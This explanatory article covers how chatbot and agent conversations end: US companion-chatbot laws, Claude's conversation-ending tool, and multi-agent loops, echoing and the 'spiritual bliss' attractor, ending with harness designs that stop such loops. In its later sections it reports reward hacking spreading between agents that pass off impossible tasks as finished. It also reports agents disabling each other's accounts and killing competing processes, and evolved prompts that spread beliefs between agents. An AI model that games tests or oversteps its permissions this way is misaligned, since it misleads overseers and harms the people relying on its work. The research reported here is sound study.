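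The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It doesn't require the company to suggest a break. California's reminder must suggest one and tell the minor that the chatbot isn't human, according to the text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Only New York's attorney general can enforce the New York notice, whereas California lets people sue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. Under California's law, someone injured by a violation can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

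With SB 243's three-hour interval, a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening may never see a reminder. The law also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a five-minute pause restarts the three hours. A turn counter that resets to zero on every restart has the same weakness.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier, broader version of the bill that would have required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. That version also didn't limit the three-hour notices to minors. The manipulation clause could have covered the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found, but it isn't in the signed law. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reported that James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the result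 "heavily watered down".

Both states returned to the subject in 2026. New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that goes further than earlier restrictions, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law's text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors, including emotional appeals, flattery, and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions. A company may offer these features only to users it has checked and found to be adults, so the ban also covers adults whose age the company hasn't checked. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. The law leaves the three-hour notice in place.

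A companion that begged a 15-year-old not to leave would plainly break this law. The hint about one more thing might not, because it doesn't express emotion or claim to be human. New York also bans replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails, but that ban would cover the hint only if the company had a guardrail against delaying goodbyes.

California's new law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. They must also turn off push notifications by default, which removes another way of drawing the child back.

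The one-hour and two-hour limits are defaults that only a parent with an account linked to the child's can change, so nobody can extend them for a 17-year-old with no linked account. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone, so some adults could be limited to two hours a day.

The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots together, so a child can't avoid it by switching characters. But the child can switch to another company's app and get another two hours. The session limit is even looser because the law doesn't define how long a child must stay away before a new session begins.

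The law also addresses drift by requiring companies to guard against the "degradation" of their child safety measures if they want to let chatbots remember earlier conversations with users aged 16 or over. It lists limits on multi-turn conversations as one possible control.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that even OpenAI supported the measure. However, California will apparently require neither the break reminder for known minors nor the time limits in the first half of 2027, which looks like an oversight. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the break reminder. The deletion has no start date of its own, and California laws without one usually take effect on 1 January of the following year. The time limits do not begin until 1 July 2027.

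The law requires companies to test by 2028 whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but not whether children stop chatting when they see a reminder.

### When the model ends the chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. The model does this by calling a tool. Unlike an ordinary completion signal, the tool call also stops the user from sending more messages in that conversation.

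Anthropic intended the feature for rare, extreme cases in which a user keeps making harmful requests or abusing the model. Heated or controversial discussion isn't enough. Claude may use the tool only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user explicitly asks it to end the chat. When a user asks this in Anthropic's demonstration, Claude first warns that the conversation will close permanently and asks for confirmation.

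Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This exception takes priority over the welfare reasons for the feature, but Claude has to judge the risk from the transcript alone, and someone in a crisis may also be abusive.

The user can start a new chat immediately, and their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic included this option so that people wouldn't lose important long-running conversations.

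Anthropic added the feature mainly to protect the model, in case it has interests that matter morally. Anthropic is "highly uncertain" whether it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic calls a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. When it could end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. The feature can be justified without proof that Claude has feelings. If there is some chance that abusive conversations harm the model, and ending a few of them inconveniences users very little, the precaution is worth taking.

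The tests are weak evidence of welfare, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. A model with that training would avoid such conversations whether or not it experienced anything, and its statements about its own preferences come from training too. This doesn't refute the argument from precaution, which requires only a small chance that the model can be harmed.

The feature may also have limited effect, because an abusive user can open a new chat or edit an old message within seconds. The model then starts again without the closed exchange in its transcript. Locking the account would be more effective, but anyone the model cut off by mistake would lose far more. Anthropic chose the version that is easy to get around, which makes sense when the benefit is so uncertain.

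### What the user loses

These endings differ greatly in what they take away, and the most dramatic one isn't the most costly.

| How the chat ends | What the user loses | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves | Nothing, or a minute or two if the reply delays them | Come back whenever they like |
| Bing's limit of five questions | The model's memory of the conversation | Start a new topic, up to the daily limit |
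| California's daily limit for children | The company's companion chatbots for the rest of the day | Use another company's chatbot, or ask a parent with a linked account to change the limit |
| Claude ends the chat | The ability to add messages to that chat | Start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue |

When Claude closes a chat by mistake, the user can continue in a new branch almost immediately. A child who reaches California's daily limit may have to wait until the next day. Nothing the chatbot says can extend a time limit, which is an advantage, but the limit applies equally to idle chats and requests for help.

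SB 1119 makes no exception to its time limits for a child in distress. But it requires a crisis protocol, including a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline, and companies should make sure the protocol still works after the time runs out. They could block ordinary messages but keep a button on the screen for calling the hotline. A warning ten minutes before the limit would give the child time to finish what they were saying.

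## What agents do when they talk to each other without a user

When two agents talk to each other, even a goodbye gets a reply, so the conversation may not end on its own. Developers first encountered this problem in their own projects. Researchers have since run thousands of such conversations to see where they lead.

### Thank-you loops and all-night chats

AutoGen agents that ran on GPT-3.5 often finished their task and then kept thanking and congratulating each other. AutoGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this a "gratitude loop". Under the standard instructions, the assistant was supposed to write "TERMINATE" when it finished. AutoGen's developers blamed the loop on GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, because GPT-4 had "no problem remembering instructions". AG2's *Install the correct package* also warns about these loops.

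The suggested fix is to end the user's request with a note that forbids expressions of appreciation and tells the agent to write "TERMINATE" if "Thank you" or "You're welcome" comes up. According to AutoGen, this works around 90% of the time, so about one conversation in ten still needs another way to stop. Models that remember instructions better can still be polite. The writer in Microsoft's haiku chat ran on GPT-4o and used its last permitted message to thank the critic.

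A later model did something similar while doing a real job. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, using first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. The two discussed strategy in their own Slack channel. Some mornings, staff found that the agents had chatted all night and moved on from business to "eternal transcendence".

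In the messages Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius answers with an "ultimate final confirmation" and a list of results, including revenue growth from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline". The agents keep declaring the work complete, but each declaration gives the other agent another message to answer.

Anthropic eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", but it doesn't give the new prompt or say how often the chats happened, so it is hard to tell how reliable the fix was. Cash was also a poor check on Claudius, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A third agent, which designed merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks its clearly separate role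 helped.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic had already seen conversations like this in tests, which it described in May 2025 in its system card for Claude 4 (a report on the model's testing and behaviour). It had two instances of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, a setup researchers call self-play. The instances had no task and no user, only a prompt such as "You have complete freedom".

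In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic messages. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or empty space that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts that Anthropic analysed, about 96 times each on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

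Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points. Here it means a pattern of style or content that a model's long conversations repeatedly settle into. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The figure of 90–100% refers to the early talk of consciousness. For the spiritual stage, Anthropic says only "most". But Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply the figure to the whole progression.

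The pattern was less common when Opus 4 had a specific task or role. In automated audits that assigned one, sometimes a harmful one, the model reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. When one auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began by planning a network of darknet sites and later wrote, "The gateless gate stands open."

The option to leave had a larger effect. When Anthropic let the instances end their conversation at any time, the instances ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

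### Where newer models end up

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns for each model. The conversations ended differently from one generation to the next:

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
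| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 0.2 for Opus 4.5. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, often about its own experience.

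Mythos Preview writes far better than GPT-3.5 but has the same trouble ending a conversation. In one exchange, two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer if another symbol came. The other thanked it for the gift and said its own message was the last word, but the first replied with a turtle emoji.

The bliss pattern also appears in models from other companies besides Anthropic. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports self-play conversations of 60 messages with seven models. Each conversation opened with "Hello!" and had no task. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual phases within the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly remained in earlier phases.

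This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onward, which includes Sonnet 4.5, but the two teams counted different things. Anthropic classified how conversations ended, and described bliss as long sequences of capital-letter affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort stretches of 14 messages into six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". A quiet exchange of meditative lines would fit Lopez-Sola and colleagues' definition but not Anthropic's.

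After the conversations, the models gave safe answers to harmful requests more often than before, and the improvement was larger after conversations that had reached bliss. However, those conversations came largely from different models than the ones that hadn't reached it, so the larger improvement may be due to the models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, which suggests that the spiritual content may matter little.

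The newest models are mostly missing from this research. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave surveys to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but didn't run them in dialogue. Ko and Geiping included GPT-4o mini, an old model, in their debates, and Maiti and colleagues also used old models in their December 2025 study.

### Measuring an attractor

Judging whether a message is "spiritual" takes some interpretation. Ko and Geiping used a more general measure that can detect any recurring pattern. They had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent told to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Some pairs used the same model for both agents, and others used two different models.

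They converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers in which similar texts get similar values. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic, which removes much of the subject matter and leaves the model's way of discussing it. They used the final message of each debate as its endpoint.

Self-play debates started in much the same region and moved apart, each model toward a region of its own. To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping defined a basin separation score for each model A:

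S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A), taking the minimum over all other models B

W(A) is the average squared distance from A's endpoints to their centre, so it measures how spread out they are. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance from an endpoint of A to an endpoint of B. Ko and Geiping take a score above one to mean that the nearest other model's endpoints are farther away than A's spread. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

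That test is too easy, because every model passes it. The average squared distance between two groups of points always splits into three parts:

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the centres)²

Dividing by W(A) always gives a score of at least 1. Suppose two models each have endpoints at 0 and 2 on a line, so W is 1 for both. The four squared distances between the two groups are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so each model scores 2 even though the groups are identical. Four of the eight models in the study scored below 2. For those four, the centre of the nearest group is closer than the typical spread of the model's own endpoints.

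The repeated runs are better evidence because when Ko and Geiping ran some debates three times with different random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions each time. The models also moved apart when neither agent had a side to defend, so the debate roles didn't cause the pattern.

In debates between different models, one model often moved more than the other. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint shifted toward the one its partner reaches in self-play, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means the whole distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.266 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665, although the published list of pairs includes GPT-4.1 nano only once. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

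The endpoints of mixed conversations also moved off the line between the two models' self-play endpoints, by about 0.8 of the distance between those two endpoints. Some of this shift may be random variation between runs. But it means self-play is an incomplete guide to mixed conversations, which don't simply end at a compromise between the two models' habits.

### Echoing the other side

An agent can also stray from its task when it has a job to do and something to bargain over. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent to book hotel rooms, sell cars or buy supplies. Each agent had a tool for ending the conversation and private instructions about what counted as a good deal. The Salesforce researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, including some between a doctor agent and a patient agent.

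The researchers were looking for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and starts to talk like its partner. In one conversation, the agent that was supposed to book a room began to write like a hotel and proposed a package, which a human customer would be very unlikely to do. The hotel's agent accepted the offer without correcting the mistake.

Echoing rates in the business conversations ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending mainly on the model. GPT-5 had the lowest rates on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. Reasoning before each reply lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer agent outright that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue lowered the rate for some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% whatever the prompt.

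In medical consultations, most models didn't echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient keeps the roles distinct. The exceptions were GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini 2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30%), which had a low rate in business.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and the researchers connect it with conversations growing longer. But these conversations were short, averaging 9.6 turns with echoing and 8.7 without. Echoing therefore tended to start near the end, when both sides may be confirming the same terms in similar words. An experiment that made the agents bargain for longer could show whether they echo because the conversation is long or because they are close to a deal.

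A company that counts completed sales would miss the problem, because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal. The researchers looked for echoing only in these conversations, so they can't tell whether echoing makes a deal less likely. They did find that a booking can go through after the customer's agent has stopped representing the customer.

The most effective remedy was a reply format with two fields:

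```
role:     customer booking a hotel room
message:  That is over my budget. Do you have a smaller room?
```

The agent has to state its role in every reply, but the harness passes only the message to the other agent. Restating the role keeps the agent's instructions from appearing only at the distant start of the transcript. With this format, the GPT and Claude Sonnet models echoed in 9% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues left out the Gemini models because those couldn't combine tools with structured replies, so the 9% can't be compared with the 70% at the top of the original range. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns worked less well because it disrupted the flow of the conversation.

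### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents can influence each other through shared work, without talking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test could be passed only with a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or write "ABORT" and explain why. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer, passing off an impossible task as finished.

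Most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When the Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations: the label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show how to pass. There is evidence for both. Lone agents given one sentence about how acceptance worked, and no example to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work cheated in 4 of 68. But 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, so permission can't be the only explanation.

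Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The effect depended on what stayed in the transcript. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated again in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so a restart removed most of the difference.

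A warning from an honest teammate worked best if it came early. A warning posted in the team chat before any code had been labelled cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test without a warning in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread through ordinary messages. They used a model to evolve prompts that make an agent adopt a belief and pass it on, then gave one of these prompts to one agent in a team of six coding agents. In one run, a message about whale welfare led a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to start a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" while they were programming.

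Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of them. The successful prompts often mentioned consciousness, persistence and "resonance", largely regardless of the idea they carried. This vocabulary overlaps with that of the bliss conversations, though the prompts had a different purpose. Because the researchers selected the prompts for their ability to spread, the experiment shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it happens on its own.

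### Three explanations for the drift

One explanation for the bliss pattern, which Ko and Geiping trace to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that small biases grow. Each instance returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth, and the increases compound. A toy model shows how quickly this could happen. If a tendency of strength x grows by 10% with every turn, then after n turns its strength is

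x · 1.1ⁿ

A tendency that grows by 10% each turn would be 10.8 times as strong after 25 turns. Growth of 5% a turn would make it 3.4 times as strong, and 20% would make it 95 times as strong. If each turn instead weakened the tendency by 10%, only 7% of it would be left. Two models with nearly the same habits could therefore behave very differently by the end of a long exchange.

The toy model also suggests why a person might prevent the drift. Suppose a person writes every second message and returns only 80% of the warmth in the language model's reply. Each pair of messages then multiplies the tendency by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and after 24 turns about a fifth of it remains. These rates are invented for illustration, and real conversations can't grow warmer without limit.

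Conversation between agents may amplify some tendencies, but some evidence suggests it doesn't amplify all of them. When Ko and Geiping let two instances of a model discuss a topic without assigning them sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing more extreme.

A conversation can also escalate without a second model. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also tested how the model responds when a user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, Mythos Preview began telling stories, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, with casts of animals and climaxes at round numbers. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Since the user showed no enthusiasm for the model to build on, it could only have been building on its own earlier messages.

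A different explanation is that developers train chat models to serve people, so when two of them talk, each may wait for requests that the other doesn't have and agree with whatever the other says. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems in Project Vend. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customer agents echoed more often than seller agents, and suggest this is because the training data contain more of the company's side of such conversations.

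The differences between Claude generations are consistent with an effect of training, but they don't show which part of training is responsible. Meta also trained its Llama 3.1 models to assist people, yet they echoed in only about 10% of business conversations, so such training doesn't lead to a high rate of echoing by itself.

The third possibility is that the agents run out of things to talk about. In self-play, everything after the prompt comes from the same model, so nothing outside the conversation can change its direction. Anthropic noticed that instances sometimes invented a small task to do together but drifted away from it within a few turns. The "hi" experiment also fits this explanation, because the user supplied no information. So does the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that idle agents were more susceptible to ideas spreading between agents. Echoing fits less well, because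 agents in those conversations could look up rooms, cars and prices.

These explanations are compatible. Training could supply the initial habit, a lack of news could leave it unopposed, and amplification could make it grow. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Experiment | If amplification is the cause | If training for human partners is the cause | If lack of information is the cause |
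|---|---|---|---|
| Remove praise from each message before passing it on | Drift slows or stops | Little change | Little change |
| Give the agents an unrelated new fact every few turns | Little change | Little change | Drift slows or stops |
| Compare a model before and after its chat training | Both versions drift | Only the trained version drifts | Both versions drift |

The third experiment is the hardest to interpret, because a model without chat training may not keep up a conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with and without chat training on a survey and a safety test, but not in dialogue. In the second experiment, a control group should receive messages of the same length with nothing new in them. Otherwise, the interruption alone could explain any improvement.

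### From staged chats to working systems

Staged conversations are more useful for discovering how a model can go wrong than for predicting how often it will, because small details change the rates too much. One sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44% in Vaid's experiment, and Opus 4's conversations ended after about seven turns when leaving was an option. A company whose agents have a task, a way to leave and regular messages from customers shouldn't expect the 30-turn results.

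Project Vend shows that agents can fall into this pattern even when they have a task. Claudius and Cash had a business to run and still ended up writing about transcendence, as agents did in the staged conversations. But this was one shop with two agents on the same model, and the published account doesn't report how often this happened. The evidence on gratitude loops is similarly limited. Enough developers ran into them to justify an entry in AutoGen's documentation, but it doesn't report how many conversations they affected.

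Most staged conversations also use two copies of one model, which may exaggerate how alike the agents behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 30 agents assigned to build a game together. Without coordinating, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real-world use, which will have different histories and often different models.

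Agents with firm goals may get into a conflict that doesn't end. In one experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that killed competing processes on a loop.

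Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their instructions to each other and asked for a human to decide. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents were still fighting when time ran out.

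## Giving agent-to-agent exchanges a way to end

Two agents can fail to end an exchange even when both stay on task. Suppose the lamp shop has a writer agent draft a recall notice and a checker agent review it. The shop tells the checker to flag every fault and the writer to answer every flag. The checker objects to a vague sentence, the writer rewrites it, and the checker finds the new sentence too long. Both agents are following their instructions, but the shop hasn't told them what to do when a draft is good enough.

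A reviewer whose job is to find faults will usually find one. If the exchange ends only when the reviewer has no objections, and it objects to 90% of drafts regardless of their quality, the chance that the exchange is still going after n rounds is 0.9ⁿ, or 35% after ten rounds. If it objects 99% of the time, the chance is 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred.

Handoffs can go in circles too. Suppose the shop's returns agent passes refunds above £50 to the accounts agent, and the accounts agent passes any request without an order number to the returns agent. If a customer wants £80 back and has lost the order number, the two agents will keep passing the request back and forth, each following its rule correctly. A step limit on each agent won't stop this if every handoff starts a new turn and resets the step count.

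### How often agents repeat themselves or miss the ending

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual source for figures. It lists 14 types of failure, called MAST, and uses them to label more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures recorded, and agents that didn't recognise the condition for stopping made up 12.4%. These are shares of failures, not of runs, and a chart in the same paper gives different numbers. In one run, an agent whose problem had no solution kept receiving the reply "Continue".

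Newer studies also find a lot of repetition, though it's less clear how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, and repeated steps were the most common failure with every model. The researchers counted 86 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini, repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so a repeated step is poor evidence that a run is in trouble. (The paper also lists 15.7% and 12.4% as rates for its own runs. These match the MAST figures exactly and probably come from there.)

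In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) found that redundant, low-value or repetitive actions made up 16.4% of the small errors that didn't decide the outcome by themselves. This isn't an independent check on MAST, because more than half of the runs came from the MAST collection, which used older models such as GPT-4o.

How often a limit has to end the run depends on the system. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) attributed 17.24% of failures in an AutoGen coding system to the limit on rounds, compared with 5.26% in a second system and none in SWE-Agent. The samples seem to have been tiny. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 29, 19 and 39 failures, which would mean the limit accounted for five failures in the AutoGen system and one in the second.

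These shares depend on what the researchers count as a failure. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failures from GitHub discussions and code changes, and 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of those involved tools, outside services and infrastructure. Repetition and missed endings are common among coordination failures, but nobody has a good estimate of how many working systems they affect.

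### Building the ending into the exchange

The shop can fix the recall notice by deciding how the exchange ends before it begins:

```
requirements = ["names the lamp model", "gives the return address",
                "stays under 150 words"]

draft = run_turn(writer, request)
for review in range(1, 5):                 # at most four reviews
    failed = run_turn(checker, draft, requirements)
    if not failed:
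        deliver(draft)                     # closes the exchange
        break
    if review == 4:
        ask_person(draft, failed)          # also closes it
        break
    draft = run_turn(writer, failed)
```

The first decision is which component controls when the exchange ends, and here it is the harness. The checker can influence when that happens by returning an empty list, but neither agent can prolong the exchange past four drafts and four reviews.

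One agent can instead decide when the exchange ends. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with its own files and tools. Only the lead agent could submit the result and close the task. Lead agents routinely submitted before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In other runs, agents kept asking each other for information they had already heard was unavailable, and the lead never submitted anything. An exchange that relies on one agent to end it therefore also needs a hard limit. When Cemri and colleagues redesigned one of their systems so that a single agent decided when the work was finished, they added a cutoff on the number of iterations.

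An owner may also help with errors during the exchange. In the runs that Huang and colleagues studied, a managing agent dealt with 9.8% of the small errors and a fellow agent with 1.4%. These figures are observational, so they don't show that adding a manager to a team would fix more errors.

The second decision is what counts as done. The checker in the sketch may reject a draft only for failing a listed requirement. It can criticize the tone in a note to the shop, but the note doesn't reopen the draft. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* likewise tells developers to write down what "done" means before the loop starts.

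Agreement between the agents is a bad definition of done, even though the harness can detect it easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined multi-round debates in which several agents discussed a question. Agents agreed too early in 71% of the debates that ended with a wrong answer and 20% of those that ended with a right one.

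Next, an agent needs a way to send a message that nobody has to answer. In the sketch, `deliver` sends the notice to the shop and calls neither agent again. In a freer conversation, each message can carry a field such as `reply_expected: no`. The recipient's harness then stores the message in the history without calling the model. The harness has to enforce this because a model's promise to stay silent isn't reliable, as the two instances of Mythos Preview showed with their sonnet. If the closing message contains a mistake, the recipient can open a new exchange to correct it, but that exchange should count toward the same limit as the old one.

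Rounds and handoffs need their own limits, and each request should carry its count with it. In the refund example, the harness can attach a list of the agents that have already handled the request. When the accounts agent tries to send it back to the returns agent, the harness blocks the handoff because the returns agent is on the list and nobody has added new information. It then prompts the customer for another way to find the order, such as the email address they used. A similar rule would help with the repeated questions in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs. After a second "unavailable", the harness could stop passing on the question and instruct the agent to work without the answer or look elsewhere. However, "unavailable" is sometimes wrong. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched the page with a script.

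Some evidence suggests that long discussions do little good. Pitre and colleagues' main collection contains 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers, individual mistakes often became group mistakes, and later rounds tended to reinforce them. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. It therefore makes sense to allow another round mainly when an agent has something new to contribute. However, the study used open models, some of them small, and a collection of failures can't show how often a later round corrects a wrong answer.

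If the agents still disagree when they reach the limit, the harness sends the disagreement to a person. A manager agent in the same conversation is not an adequate substitute, since in Pitre and colleagues' debates a hierarchy made the group switch back and forth less but didn't reduce failures overall. The person needs the latest draft, the requirement in dispute and each agent's reason, which fit on one screen. The developer must also decide what happens if nobody responds. For a recall notice, the shop might send the last version that a person approved, but for a refund it should probably do nothing until someone answers.

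### When the agents have different owners

All of this works only if one developer controls the program between the agents, and often nobody does. In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, a software team explains that a customer may want to connect an agent built "on a framework we don't run, whose source we will never see". The team can't add a round counter to that agent, read its instructions or switch it off.

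Email has had this problem for decades. If Ana writes to Ben just before they both go on holiday, Ben's out-of-office program replies, Ana's program replies to that, and the two could continue until Ana or Ben returns. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), the internet standards document also known as RFC 3834, sets out rules to prevent such loops. The rules are also meant to prevent "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, in which each message triggers several more, each of which does the same.

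Under the main rule, a program that replies automatically should mark its reply with the header field `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`, and it should not reply automatically to a message that has an `Auto-Submitted` field unless the field's value is "no". If Ben's program sends Ana one marked notice, Ana's program detects the mark and doesn't reply, so the exchange ends.

Now suppose that Ana's program doesn't follow the standard and answers Ben's notice with an unmarked one. Ben's program treats it as a message from a person, so the mark doesn't stop the loop. A second rule stops it: a program shouldn't send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default. Ben's program has recorded that it already answered Ana, so it doesn't send her another notice within that period, whatever her program does.

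Agents can't adopt the first rule unchanged, because all their messages are automatic and no exchange would get past the first message. Instead, they can mark the messages that need no reply. The second rule matters more because it works even when the other side doesn't cooperate. Agents reword their messages, so the harness should count the messages exchanged with each counterpart rather than look for identical ones.

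### Task states in A2A

Agents with different owners can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google created and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2025. One agent asks another to do a task, and the second reports the task's state. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the possible states, and General Intelligence Systems' *Protocol Operations* describes the two states in which a task waits for the requester.

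| State | Who has to act next |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent doing the task |
| Input required, authentication required | The requester |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Nobody; the task is closed |

The closed states let agents end an exchange without a model having to interpret a farewell. When a task is "completed", the requester's harness can take the result and stop. This works only if the agents use tasks. A2A also lets them exchange plain messages, which have no state to close.

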